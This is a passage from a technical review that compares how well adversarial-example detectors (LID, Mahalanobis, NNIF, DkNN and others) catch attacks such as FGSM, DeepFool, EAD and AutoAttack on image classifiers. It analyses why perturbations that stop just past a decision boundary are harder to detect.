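| LID | 90.1% → 98.2% | 95.4% → 84.5% | 82.5% → 70.9% |
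| Mahalanobis | 96.8% → 99.8% | 95.0% → 86.3% | 68.9% → 68.3% |
| NNIF | 87.8% → 100% | 98.0% → 79.8% | 87.0% → 70.0% |

The extra layers made every detector better at catching FGSM and worse at catching the other two attacks. With only the last layer, LID and NNIF detected DeepFool better than FGSM, even though they were fitted to FGSM. The additional weights apparently went to signs that FGSM, but not DeepFool, leaves in the early layers. NNIF with all layers reached 99.3% when Cohen and colleagues fitted it to DeepFool, so the information needed to detect DeepFool was still there.

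A detector with two million weights can specialise even more. FGSM at ε = 0.1 changes almost every pixel value by about 25 brightness steps. Once a network learns to detect that change, its training error is almost zero, so further training does little to teach it fainter signals. DeepFool images have no such obvious signal, so a network trained on them has to rely on fainter ones, which FGSM images often contain too.

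### Attacks do not form a single ladder

The AutoAttack results show that attacks differ in more than how hard they are to detect, so a defender can't train on the hardest one and be safe from the rest. The detector trained on DeepFool has an AUC of 39.7% on AutoAttack at ε = 0.02 and 34.8% at ε = 8/255, which would make AutoAttack the harder attack to detect. But the detector trained on AutoAttack has an AUC of only 72.4% on DeepFool, far below the 94.5% that training on DeepFool gives, which would imply the opposite.

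The detector trained on FGSM, a very simple attack, reaches 95.6% on AutoAttack, so AutoAttack is not hard to detect in itself. The detector trained on DeepFool does worse than chance on AutoAttack, so it tends to score AutoAttack images as less likely to be adversarial than clean ones.

As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, let *u* measure the pixel noise visible in the early layers and *v* measure how evenly the late layers are divided between two classes.

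| Images | *u* (early noise) | *v* (late ambiguity) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 2 |
| FGSM | 9 | 4 |
| DeepFool | 1 | 5 |
| AutoAttack | 7 | 0 |

A detector trained on FGSM would rely on *u*, so it would catch AutoAttack but fail to distinguish DeepFool images from clean ones. A detector trained on DeepFool would have to rely on *v*. It would also catch FGSM, but it would score AutoAttack images as even cleaner than clean images. This is roughly the CIFAR-100 result. AutoAttack's low *v* is plausible because its PGD steps continue past the boundary, like the repeated steps that defeated Ma and colleagues' uncertainty detector.

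Another experiment by Wang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They gave their detector only one input at a time and trained and tested it on the same attack. Given only the raw CIFAR-100 image, the detector had an AUC of 99.9% on AutoAttack but 79.7% on DeepFool. The most useful single input for DeepFool was the last of the five layers, which gave an AUC of 88.9%.

Other results fit this explanation less well. PGD also continues past the boundary, and AutoAttack includes two versions of it, yet the DeepFool detector had an AUC of 91.7% on PGD at 8/255. Some of the difference between the PGD and AutoAttack results may arise because Wang and colleagues generated the AutoAttack images with one software library and the FGSM, DeepFool and PGD images with another, and the two may scale or round images differently.

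The choice of classifier also changes the results. When Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with Inception-V3, the detector trained on DeepFool had an AUC of 73.5% on AutoAttack at 8/255 and 92.2% at 0.02. The detector trained on FGSM (0.1), which had done so well on AutoAttack with ResNet-34, had an AUC of only 26.7% on AutoAttack at 0.02. When the eleven training sets are ranked by their detectors' lowest scores on CIFAR-100, DeepFool is the worst with ResNet-34 and the best with Inception-V3.

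### Training on several attacks

The obvious remedy is to train on more than one attack. Gong and colleagues trained a single detector on a mix of FGSM and JSMA images, and it was more than 99% accurate on both, although training on only one of the attacks had not prepared it for the other. They did not test it on a third attack, so the result does not show whether it would detect attacks missing from its training data.

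Wang and colleagues recommend combining a detector trained on DeepFool with one trained on PGD, especially for tasks with many classes. They report no scores for the combination, but their results for the individual detectors suggest how well it could work. With ResNet-34 and PGD at ε = 0.02, the better of the two detectors has an AUC of at least 91.7% on every attack in the CIFAR-100 test. With Inception-V3, the better detector in the same pair reaches only 73.5% on AutoAttack at 8/255, but replacing the PGD detector with one trained at 8/255 would raise this to 92.4%. The best pair therefore depends on the classifier, and a defender would have to run the full set of tests on the actual system to find it.

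These figures are also too favourable, because the operator doesn't know which of the two detectors is right. Flagging an image when either detector flags it would add false positives, as with Liu and colleagues' side-by-side detectors. Averaging their scores avoids that, but the DeepFool detector confidently scores AutoAttack images as clean, which counts against the PGD detector's correct scores.

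A detector may face an attack that its training set lacks, however many attacks that set includes. *Adversarial Examples* raises this objection to the extra-class method, which needs examples of an attack to detect it, but the objection also applies to the other three designs. Metzen and colleagues had already said that training detectors to recognise many kinds of attack at once was "essential" for safety and security uses.

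Detectors can also make mistakes when clean inputs differ from those they were trained on. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) trained a detector for particle-physics classifiers on simulated collisions and tested it on real ones from the CMS experiment at CERN. The detector accepted most of the unaltered real events, and about 80% even at strict thresholds, but it wrongly flagged some as adversarial.

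A detector's good results on one unseen attack are weak evidence that it will catch another. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, trained only on PGD, did well against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Wang and colleagues' PGD-trained detectors also did well against that attack, but on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34 they did much worse against DeepFool and the Elastic-Net attack (EAD).

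## Detection scores attack by attack

The claim that detectors handle FGSM and JSMA well but DeepFool and EAD poorly comes mainly from two comparisons, one by Cohen and colleagues in 2019 and one with much the same design by Wang and colleagues in 2023. Both use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with ResNet-34 as the main classifier. The attackers are oblivious to the detector, and the researchers fit each detector to the same attack they test it on, which favours the defender.

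### Four detectors in 2019

Cohen and colleagues trained each classifier on 49,000 images, set aside 1,000 for fitting the detectors and tested on 10,000 more. They discarded every image that the classifier mislabelled even without an attack. This removed about 32% of the test images for CIFAR-100, compared with 8% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for SVHN. A detector in use would also receive those difficult images and might flag many of them, so the CIFAR-100 scores are probably too favourable.

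The table gives AUCs. DkNN uses only the last hidden layer, and the other detectors use all layers.

| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 87.8% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 98.2% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 99.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | NNIF | 99.96% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | DkNN | 93.7% | 83.5% | 76.7% | 78.4% |
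| CIFAR-100 | LID | 92.3% | 78.6% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 99.9% | 96.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | NNIF | 99.96% | 97.5% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| SVHN | DkNN | 85.2% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| SVHN | LID | 99.9% | 97.1% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| SVHN | Mahalanobis | 100% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| SVHN | NNIF | 100% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 97.4% |

On CIFAR-100, all four detectors do worse against DeepFool and EAD than against FGSM and JSMA. LID is barely better than guessing against DeepFool and EAD, and the Mahalanobis detector scores more than 30 points lower against either of them than against JSMA. On the two ten-class datasets, the detectors have little trouble with DeepFool. The Mahalanobis detector reaches 97.5% and 97.9% against it, and DkNN detects it better than it detects FGSM.

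Even in the comparison that best supports the claim, DeepFool and EAD are not always the two hardest attacks to detect. EAD is harder than DeepFool on both ten-class datasets, but on SVHN the hardest attack for every detector is PGD, with AUCs from 79.1% for DkNN to 96.2% for NNIF. PGD is also the hardest attack for DkNN on CIFAR-100, at 73.8%.

The EAD scores for CIFAR-10 probably describe only the half of the images that were easiest to attack, whereas the DeepFool scores describe nearly all of them. EAD fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 48% of the test images and DeepFool on 96%. Cohen and colleagues don't state whether failed attempts count as adversarial, but the scores suggest that they probably don't. If they did count, and a failed run returned the original image, no detector could score above about 74% on EAD (a perfect score on 48% of the images and chance on the other 52%), but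 all four score above 83%.

### How the choice of layers widens the gap

Cohen and colleagues also fitted LID, the Mahalanobis detector and NNIF to each attack using only the last hidden layer. Each cell in the table shows the CIFAR-100 AUC with that layer alone, followed by the AUC with all layers.

| Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 80.7% → 92.3% | 74.3% → 78.6% | 52.3% → 51.6% | 52.1% → 51.1% |
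| Mahalanobis | 83.9% → 99.9% | 90.2% → 96.4% | 62.1% → 62.1% | 61.7% → 62.9% |
| NNIF | 87.2% → 99.96% | 86.6% → 97.5% | 84.2% → 77.2% | 72.4% → 74.9% |

Adding the earlier layers gains between 11 and 16 points for FGSM and almost nothing for DeepFool or EAD. On this dataset, the earlier layers help little against DeepFool or EAD even when the detectors are fitted to those attacks. For NNIF, the gap between FGSM and DeepFool grows from 3 points with the last layer alone to 23 points with all layers.

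NNIF gets worse at detecting DeepFool when it has more information. Overfitting is a likely reason. For this attack, NNIF records 160 numbers per layer, and only about 700 of the 1,000 images set aside for fitting remained after mislabelled ones were removed. With enough layers, logistic regression has more weights than examples and can fit chance patterns in the sample. More training images, or a choice of layers for each attack, might have narrowed the gap.

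### The 2023 comparison

Wang and colleagues tested their own detector and six earlier ones on their eleven sets of adversarial images, tuning most of the earlier detectors for each attack and dataset. They repeated the tests with Inception-V3. Their CIFAR-100 classifier is more accurate than the one from 2019 (75% against 68%). The table shows some of the AUCs for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, with ε values in brackets.

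| Attack | DkNN | Mahalanobis | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (0.1) | 77.7% | 99.8% | 100% |
| FGSM (8/255) | 70.1% | 94.4% | 100% |
| JSMA | 74.5% | 96.0% | 99.99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 74.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| PGD (0.02) | 79.2% | 76.6% | 99.5% |
| AutoAttack (8/255) | 67.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 75.9% | 66.0% | 94.5% |
| EAD | 77.8% | 60.8% | 94.4% |

The Mahalanobis results agree well with those from 2019, when the detector scored 62.1% on DeepFool and 62.9% on EAD. LID's AUC similarly drops from 99.95% against FGSM at ε = 0.1 to 61% against DeepFool. This agreement is the best evidence that the gap on CIFAR-100 is real, because the two groups trained separate classifiers and generated their adversarial images with different software. Even the new detector scores lowest on DeepFool and EAD, although its scores fall by less than 6 points.

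NNIF's scores in the 2023 table match those from 2019 to the second decimal place wherever the two can be compared, and Wang and colleagues say they kept its original settings because retraining takes so long. The 2023 table therefore does not provide a second measurement of NNIF. Wang and colleagues also state that NNIF performs best with all layers, but for DeepFool on CIFAR-100 it scores 77.2% with all layers and 84.2% with only the last. Using the last-layer result would have reduced their detector's lead over NNIF from 17 points to 10.

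Part of the new detector's advantage could also come from having more training data. Its network, which has two million weights, was presumably trained on the 49,000 training images and their attacked copies, about 50 times as many as the 1,000 images used to train the NNIF detector.

The size of the gap depends on the classifier. With Inception-V3 on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC on EAD rises from 60.8% to 85.2%, while LID's is still only 62.6%. The new detector's AUC falls to 89.5% on DeepFool and 89.7% on EAD. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, the Mahalanobis detector scores lower on JSMA (88.6%) than on DeepFool (93.0%), the opposite of the claimed order.

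### Detectors that do not follow the pattern

In the 2023 test on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, DkNN does about as well against DeepFool (75.9%) and EAD (77.8%) as against FGSM at ε = 0.1 (77.7%). The earlier gap between these attacks disappeared because DkNN got worse at the easy ones, which suggests that the similar scores are not a sign of robustness. Compared with 2019, its CIFAR-100 scores are 16 points lower for FGSM and 9 points lower for JSMA, while those for DeepFool and EAD are within a point of the earlier ones.

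The number of neighbours may explain the difference. For FGSM, Cohen and colleagues compared each image with 490 neighbours on CIFAR-100 and 4,900 on CIFAR-10, while Wang and colleagues used 100 and 75. DkNN's CIFAR-10 score for DeepFool also fell from 95.8% with 4,900 neighbours to 76.9% with 100. Other differences between the studies could have contributed.

PNDetector, a classifier trained on clean images and their pixel-by-pixel negatives, fails against different attacks. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, its AUC is 90.3% against the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 23.0% against PGD at ε = 0.02 and 13.3% at 8/255. An AUC this far below 50% means it usually scores a PGD image as less suspicious than a clean one. Against AutoAttack it scores about 70% on CIFAR-100 and below 39% on CIFAR-10. With Inception-V3 on CIFAR-100, it scores 89.4% against DeepFool, practically the same as the new detector,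 but only about 70% against FGSM at either setting. However, its adversarial images came from a different attack library, because PNDetector runs on TensorFlow and the rest of the experiment on PyTorch.

BEYOND, the sixth earlier detector, compares an image with altered copies of itself and checks whether their labels and internal representations agree. The representations come from a separate network trained on unlabelled images. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, its AUC is 85.1% against EAD, between its two scores for FGSM (91.4% at ε = 0.1 and 84.0% at 8/255). With Inception-V3, it scores 88.9% against DeepFool and 90.8% and 88.2% against FGSM. BEYOND is far from perfect in all these tests, but it has no particular trouble with DeepFool or EAD.

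### The same attack name can mean different images

The two comparisons disagree most about the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table shows both groups' AUCs for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34.

| Detector | Carlini-Wagner, 2019 | Carlini-Wagner, 2023 | DeepFool, 2019 | DeepFool, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 93.8% | 74.6% | 76.7% | 75.9% |
| LID | 67.8% | 99.3% | 51.6% | 61.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 74.4% | 98.0% | 62.1% | 66.0% |

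The Carlini-Wagner attack is one of the "mighty" ones for LID and the Mahalanobis detector according to the 2019 figures, but about as easy to detect as FGSM according to the 2023 figures. The results differ mainly on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, LID scored 97.8% in the first study and 99.9% in the second.

Cohen and colleagues ran their attacks with the cleverhans library, but their paper does not list the settings. Wang and colleagues used Foolbox for the Carlini-Wagner attack, with κ = 0.8, 1,000 optimisation steps and five trial values of the constant *c*. Neither group reports the average perturbation size, which would be the obvious thing to compare.

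Whether the attacks were targeted doesn't seem to explain the difference. Cohen and colleagues mention that they ran DeepFool and EAD untargeted, which implies that their Carlini-Wagner attack aimed at a chosen class. LID and the Mahalanobis detector did worse on the 2019 images, even though targeted attacks generally need larger perturbations, which should be easier to detect.

In the 2023 experiments, a detector trained on FGSM also caught every Carlini-Wagner image but did little better than guessing against EAD. This is odd, because the two attacks used the same library, κ and number of steps. The Carlini-Wagner images may have been more distorted than necessary. Wang and colleagues describe that attack as needing a relatively large perturbation, although Chen and colleagues had measured a smaller L2 distortion for it than for EAD.

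EAD tried nine values of *c*, while the Carlini-Wagner attack tried only five. Both started at 0.1. If every trial succeeds and the program halves *c* each time, *c* is about 0.006 on the fifth trial and 0.0004 on the ninth. An attack that stops searching early may keep a larger perturbation than it needs. EAD also had an L1 term and chose its final image by L1 distortion, so the number of trials may not be the whole explanation.

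An attack's settings also affect detection scores. When Wang and colleagues lowered FGSM's perturbation limit, ε, from 0.1 to 8/255 (about 0.031), the CIFAR-100 AUCs of LID, the Mahalanobis detector, PNDetector, BEYOND and DkNN all fell, by 4.6 to 7.6 points. For PGD, lowering the limit from 8/255 to 0.02 reduced the Mahalanobis detector's score on CIFAR-100 by 13 points. On CIFAR-10, the same change reduced LID's score from 86.5% to 72.9%, far below its 96.1% for DeepFool. A table that included PGD only at the lower limit would make PGD look like a much stronger attack.

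Even DeepFool, which has few settings, can produce different images depending on which classifier output it uses. The original method uses logits, but the formula that Wang and colleagues give uses softmax probabilities. The classifier labelled their DeepFool version of the aeroplane picture "bird" with 90.81% confidence. An attack that stops just past the decision boundary should leave the classifier almost undecided, so this image apparently went well beyond it.

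Working from probabilities would produce such an overshoot. Suppose that only two classes matter and that the correct class leads by *g* logits. If the logits change linearly along the step, DeepFool reduces the lead by exactly *g* when it works from logits, which takes the image to the boundary. When it works from probabilities, it reduces the lead by

(e*ᵍ* − e⁻*ᵍ*) / 2

which is always larger than *g*. The probabilities flatten out as the classifier becomes more certain, so their slope is small and the attack overestimates the distance to the boundary.

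The classifier labelled the clean picture "aeroplane" with 90.59% confidence. If one other class had all the remaining probability, the lead was 2.26 logits. The formula gives a reduction of 4.76, which puts the wrong class ahead by 2.50, a confidence of 92%. That is close to the reported 90.81%, but the calculation is rough and covers only one picture. For a clean image with 70% confidence, the same step would end at 53%, close to the boundary. A batch of DeepFool images made this way would therefore include some very near the boundary and others far past it.

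### Eight detectors in a 2021 review

Aldahdooh and colleagues ran eight detectors in the same test environment, using only untargeted attacks and counting only successful ones. Their tests include FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool but not EAD. They report the detection rate and false positive rate at one threshold per detector, rather than AUC.

Three of the detectors, KD+BU, LID and NSS, learn from adversarial examples. KD+BU, by Feinman and colleagues, combines kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty, LID is described above, and NSS uses natural-image statistics computed from pixels. The researchers fitted KD+BU and LID to each attack but trained NSS only on PGD. The other five detectors learn only from clean images. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output for an image with its output for simplified copies, and MagNet measures how well a network trained on clean images reproduces the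 image. DNR and SFAD use extra classifiers to reject uncertain inputs, and NIC checks for unusual activity within layers and between consecutive ones.

The table gives detection rates on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates in brackets. FGSM's ε is on the 0–255 scale.

| Detector | FGSM, ε = 8 | FGSM, ε = 32 | JSMA | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 35.0% (7.3%) | 0.1% (0.0%) | 59.0% (4.3%) | 54.0% (1.4%) |
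| LID | 53.0% (3.8%) | 94.2% (0.1%) | 82.3% (3.7%) | 63.6% (6.1%) |
| NSS | 87.6% (6.6%) | 99.7% (6.6%) | 47.1% (6.6%) | 50.2% (6.6%) |
| Feature squeezing | 29.3% (5.1%) | 32.8% (5.1%) | 78.2% (5.1%) | 39.2% (5.1%) |
| MagNet | 0.7% (0.8%) | 100% (0.8%) | 0.5% (0.8%) | 57.3% (0.8%) |
| DNR | 32.1% (10.0%) | 27.2% (10.0%) | 53.3% (10.0%) | 30.2% (10.0%) |
| SFAD | 67.9% (10.9%) | 92.6% (10.9%) | 95.0% (10.9%) | 89.6% (10.9%) |
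| NIC | 43.6% (10.1%) | 87.3% (10.1%) | 51.6% (10.1%) | 84.9% (10.1%) |

Six of the eight detectors catch a larger share of DeepFool images than of FGSM images at ε = 8, although LID also raises more false alarms for DeepFool. At ε = 32, five of the eight catch a larger share of FGSM images. Whether DeepFool is harder to detect than FGSM therefore depends largely on FGSM's ε. The claim that detectors do worse against DeepFool fits the JSMA results a little better, since five detectors catch JSMA more often than DeepFool.

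None of the eight detectors did worst on DeepFool, on either CIFAR-10 or SVHN. On CIFAR-10, LID caught none of the images from L1 PGD with the smallest perturbations, and feature squeezing caught only 0.2% of PGD images at an L-infinity limit of 16. NIC caught all of those but did worst on FGSM at ε = 8.

KD+BU caught only 0.08% of FGSM images at ε = 32 but also flagged only 0.04% of clean ones. It labeled almost every image clean, so this result is weak evidence of how well its scores separate the two kinds of image.

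Results on CIFAR-100 suggest that the problem with DeepFool grows with the number of classes. Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, provides a partial test, and its results show that having more classes is not enough to produce a gap between FGSM and DeepFool detection in every detector. NSS caught 83.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8 but only 27.2% of DeepFool images, little more than the 22.7% of clean images it flagged. SFAD caught more of the DeepFool images (72.3%) than of the FGSM images (50.1%). NIC caught all the images from every attack, with a false positive rate of 10.1%. KD+BU caught no DeepFool images and only 4.8% of the FGSM images.

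Aldahdooh and colleagues also made DeepFool images on a substitute network and tested them on the original classifier. On CIFAR-10, LID detected 88.4% of these images, compared with 63.6% of images made on the classifier itself. MagNet's detection rate rose from 57.3% to 89.8% and KD+BU's from 54.0% to 83.7%, though DNR's fell. A perturbation that barely crosses one network's boundary often won't cross another's, so the images that still fooled the classifier probably had larger perturbations. An attacker without access to the classifier may therefore benefit less from DeepFool's small perturbations.

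### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons often leave out both DeepFool and EAD. Yun and colleagues included LID, DkNN and BEYOND among their baselines, but their standard tests cover FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, AutoAttack and Square Attack, which changes square patches without using gradients. High average scores on such tests don't show how well the detectors would do against DeepFool or EAD.

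Newer studies that include DeepFool report mixed results. *NCCR* (2025) provides a clear counterexample. In five sets of results, a detector trained only on FGSM had AUCs from 98.6% to 99.8% against DeepFool. The method had more difficulty with JSMA, the supposedly "mild" attack, and detected JSMA images well only after training on them. The paper attributes this to JSMA's large changes to a few pixels.

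*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several detectors on DeepFool in four tests. On one of its two measures, which has a maximum of 100, feature squeezing scored 99.5, 95.1 and 98.8 in three tests but 53.9 in the other. LID scored between 90.7 and 95.5, well above its near-random results on CIFAR-100. The paper's own detector, which tracks the neurons that matter most for a prediction, scored between 90.8 and 97.5, even though it used only FGSM images to select those neurons.

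*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) tests a general-purpose detector against FGSM, a repeated version of FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool. On CIFAR-100, the detector does worse than the 2018 Mahalanobis detector against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. The paper suggests this is because covariance estimates become unstable when there are many features and classes.

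## Why small changes near a decision boundary weaken the statistics

Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results against DeepFool and EAD to perturbation size. They argue that these two attacks change an image less than the others do, so its feature maps stay closer to those of clean images. A detector does have trouble when its statistic barely moves. But the size of a perturbation in pixels does not alone determine how far the statistic moves, and several measurements conflict with the simple version of the argument.

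### How overlap lowers the AUC

Suppose a detector's scores for clean images follow a bell curve, and an attack moves the whole curve upwards without changing its width. Let *d* be the size of the move, measured in standard deviations of the clean scores. To find the AUC, draw one clean and one adversarial image at random and subtract the clean score from the adversarial one. The difference averages *d*. Its standard deviation is √2, because the variances of two independent draws add up. The AUC is the chance that the difference is positive:

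AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Shift *d* | AUC | Detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 91% |
| 2 | 92% | 64% |
| 1 | 76% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 9% |

This is an illustration, since real scores may not follow bell curves of equal width. If the shift were proportional to the perturbation, an attack that needed a tenth of the perturbation would lower the AUC from 98% to 58%. In tests by Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 99.9% for FGSM and 62.1% for DeepFool. In this model, those AUCs correspond to shifts of about 4.3 and 0.43, so DeepFool moves the score a tenth as far.

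A detector can make up for small shifts by combining many statistics. If 25 independent statistics, each with a standard deviation of 1, all shift by 0.3, their sum shifts by 7.5 and has a standard deviation of 5. The sum therefore shifts by 1.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of 86%. This may be one reason why the performance of Wang and colleagues' network, which has many inputs, drops less against DeepFool than that of a detector using a single distance.

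Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that larger perturbations move features further. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, they attacked images with FGSM at increasing perturbation limits and passed them through the image-text model CLIP. The distance between the centres of the clean and attacked embeddings grew consistently with the limit.

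### Where in the network the difference appears

Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between clean and DeepFool images with the Bhattacharyya distance. For two distributions *p* and *q*, it is

*B* = −ln ∫ √(*p*(*x*) *q*(*x*)) d*x*

It is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. For the bell curves above, it equals *d*²/8, which is 1.1 for a shift of 3 and 0.01 for a shift of 0.3.

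In the ResNet-34 classifier, the distance was close to zero after the first block of layers and grew gradually through the later blocks. The distances were much larger in the word vectors that Wang and colleagues' detector computes from the same layers. These measurements fit the idea that a faint perturbation becomes visible only late in the network.

However, they come from clusters in t-SNE plots, which reduce hundreds of numbers per image to two and can hide differences. One set of plots shows CIFAR-10 frog images that DeepFool altered so that they were classified as birds. At the last block, the altered frogs appear inseparable from the real birds. Yet a detector trained only on that block had an AUC of 97.7% against DeepFool on the same dataset.

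Wang and colleagues provide firmer evidence from an experiment in which they gave their detector only some of its usual inputs. The table shows the detector's AUCs when tested on the attack used in training, with AutoAttack at ε = 0.02.

| Input to the detector | DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image only | 95.0% | 79.7% | 99.9% |
| First block only | 95.4% | 76.6% | 99.95% |
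| Second block only | 96.3% | 85.9% | 99.9% |
| Third block only | 96.1% | 84.0% | 99.95% |
| Fourth block only | 96.9% | 79.9% | 99.8% |
| Last block only | 97.7% | 88.9% | 99.1% |
| Last two blocks | 99.0% | 91.9% | 99.97% |
| All five blocks | 99.4% | 94.4% | 100% |

A small network can detect AutoAttack from the pixels almost every time, so adding the classifier's layers doesn't help. For DeepFool on CIFAR-100, the last two blocks together work better than any single input, and the three earlier blocks add only 2.5 points.

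The five blocks provide some of the same information. Given each block's AUC on CIFAR-100, combining them would yield an AUC of about 98.6% if their scores were normally distributed and independent, but Wang and colleagues measured 94.4%. Using more layers therefore helps against a faint perturbation, but with diminishing returns.

### Distortion does not predict which attack is harder

Cohen and colleagues found EAD harder to detect than the Carlini-Wagner attack in all twelve of their comparisons (four detectors on three datasets). EAD's L1 term makes it accept a larger L2 distortion, so this result suggests that L2 distortion doesn't determine how detectable an attack is. But Cohen and colleagues ran EAD untargeted and apparently ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against a chosen class, which takes a larger perturbation. By Chen and colleagues' measurements, that difference could make the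 two L2 distortions about equal.

In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Lu, Chen and Yu avoided this problem by running both attacks untargeted. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at five values of the confidence setting κ, and trained a separate LID detector for each combination of attack and κ. EAD used β = 0.1. The table gives the AUCs.

| κ | Carlini-Wagner | EAD, EN rule | EAD, L1 rule |
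|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 82.2% | 93.9% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 92.3% | 87.2% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 87.1% | 84.6% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 81.4% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 83.0% |

At κ = 0, the detector caught 89% of the Carlini-Wagner images but only 43% of the EAD images chosen by the EN rule and 65% of those chosen by the L1 rule. L2 distortion can't explain the difference, since the Carlini-Wagner attack is the one that minimises it.

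Neither L1 nor L2 distortion alone correctly predicts which images are harder to detect in both comparisons. EAD's images have less L1 distortion than Carlini-Wagner's and are harder to detect, as expected if smaller L1 changes weaken the statistics. Within EAD, the EN and L1 rules choose from the same kind of run, and the L1 rule picks the image with the least L1 distortion, yet at κ = 0 its images were easier to detect than the EN rule's. L2 distortion gives the right order within EAD, because the EN rule's images have less of it, but the wrong order between EAD and Carlini-Wagner.

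The difference between the two rules may be partly chance, because their order reverses at κ = 10. The 17-point gap between Carlini-Wagner and EAD under the EN rule is less likely to be chance. Lu and colleagues conclude that LID is ineffective against EAD even at low confidence and even when the defender knows the attack's settings. Nobody has fully explained why. Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, say that earlier research tended to use LID as a practical defence without fully explaining why it can detect adversarial examples.

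Perturbation size predicts detectability better within one attack than across attacks. Lowering the perturbation limit for FGSM or PGD usually lowers the AUC, as Wang and colleagues' results show. Across attacks, the direction of the perturbation matters too. Suppose a feature is the sum of 100 pixel values. Raising every pixel by 0.1 changes the feature by 10, while raising a single pixel by 1 changes it by only 1, although both perturbations have an L2 size of 1. A detector that uses feature maps responds to the change in the feature, not to the L2 size.

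### Sparse changes and changes along edges

Changing few pixels isn't enough to make an attack hard to detect, though it might make EAD's images look more natural. JSMA also changes few pixels, and the Mahalanobis detector and NNIF have little trouble with it on CIFAR-100. DeepFool changes almost every pixel and is much harder for both to detect.

Sparsity can still affect how well a particular detector works. The method in *NCCR* detects JSMA less well than DeepFool, and even its classifiers trained on JSMA images had AUCs of 96.7% to 98.0% against DeepFool. Perhaps a perturbation has to be both sparse and small, like EAD's, to escape most detectors. DeepFool would then need a different explanation.

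Krakover and colleagues offer an explanation based on the shape of the perturbation. Their detector compares an image's CLIP embedding with ten captions, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and needs neither adversarial examples nor access to the classifier. They tested it on Tiny-ImageNet alongside the Mahalanobis detector, which they tuned for each attack, and a detector that estimates noise using wavelets, which separate fine detail from coarse. The table gives AUCs for attacks on ResNet-34.

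| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Square Attack | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP captions | 94.7% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 86.3% | 85.6% |
| Wavelet noise | 99.6% | 97.4% | 70.5% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.9% | 91.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% | 68.6% |

The wavelet detector is nearly perfect against FGSM but does no better than guessing against DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues noticed that perturbations from DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack follow the outlines of objects, while those from the other attacks look more like noise. To check this, they extracted the edges from 200 images and from the perturbations added to them. The two sets of edges correlated more strongly for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner than for the other attacks. A change along an existing outline may be hard to distinguish from detail in the photograph.

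The explanation is plausible, but the test can't separate the effect of a perturbation's shape from that of its size. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the attacks with edge-like perturbations, also looked for the smallest change that worked, whereas FGSM, PGD and Square Attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The pattern also depends on the classifier. With a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better against DeepFool (AUC 63.6%) than against FGSM (61.5%).

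### The choice of wrong class

An attack that can succeed with any wrong label can move an image into the class most like its original one. CIFAR-100 has five tree classes, including maple and oak. DeepFool can change a maple's label to oak, while a targeted attack might have to change it to bicycle. The maple's nearest neighbours probably include some oaks already, so the oak label causes less of a mismatch for a detector to find.

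This could have exaggerated the gap in Cohen and colleagues' results, where apparently only DeepFool and EAD were allowed to produce any wrong class. Consistent with this, the detectors that depend most on which training images support a label did worse against those two attacks. On CIFAR-100, DkNN and NNIF had AUCs of 93.8% and 96.5% against Carlini-Wagner but below 80% against DeepFool and EAD.

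But the choice of class can't be the only cause. Krakover and colleagues ran every attack untargeted, and most of their detectors still did far worse against DeepFool than against FGSM. Lu and colleagues also used only untargeted attacks, and their LID detector still separated Carlini-Wagner from EAD.

### Nearness to the boundary

DeepFool and EAD at κ = 0 both stop just past the decision boundary. Images there may be hard to detect because they have barely left their original class, depending on how far apart the classes are.

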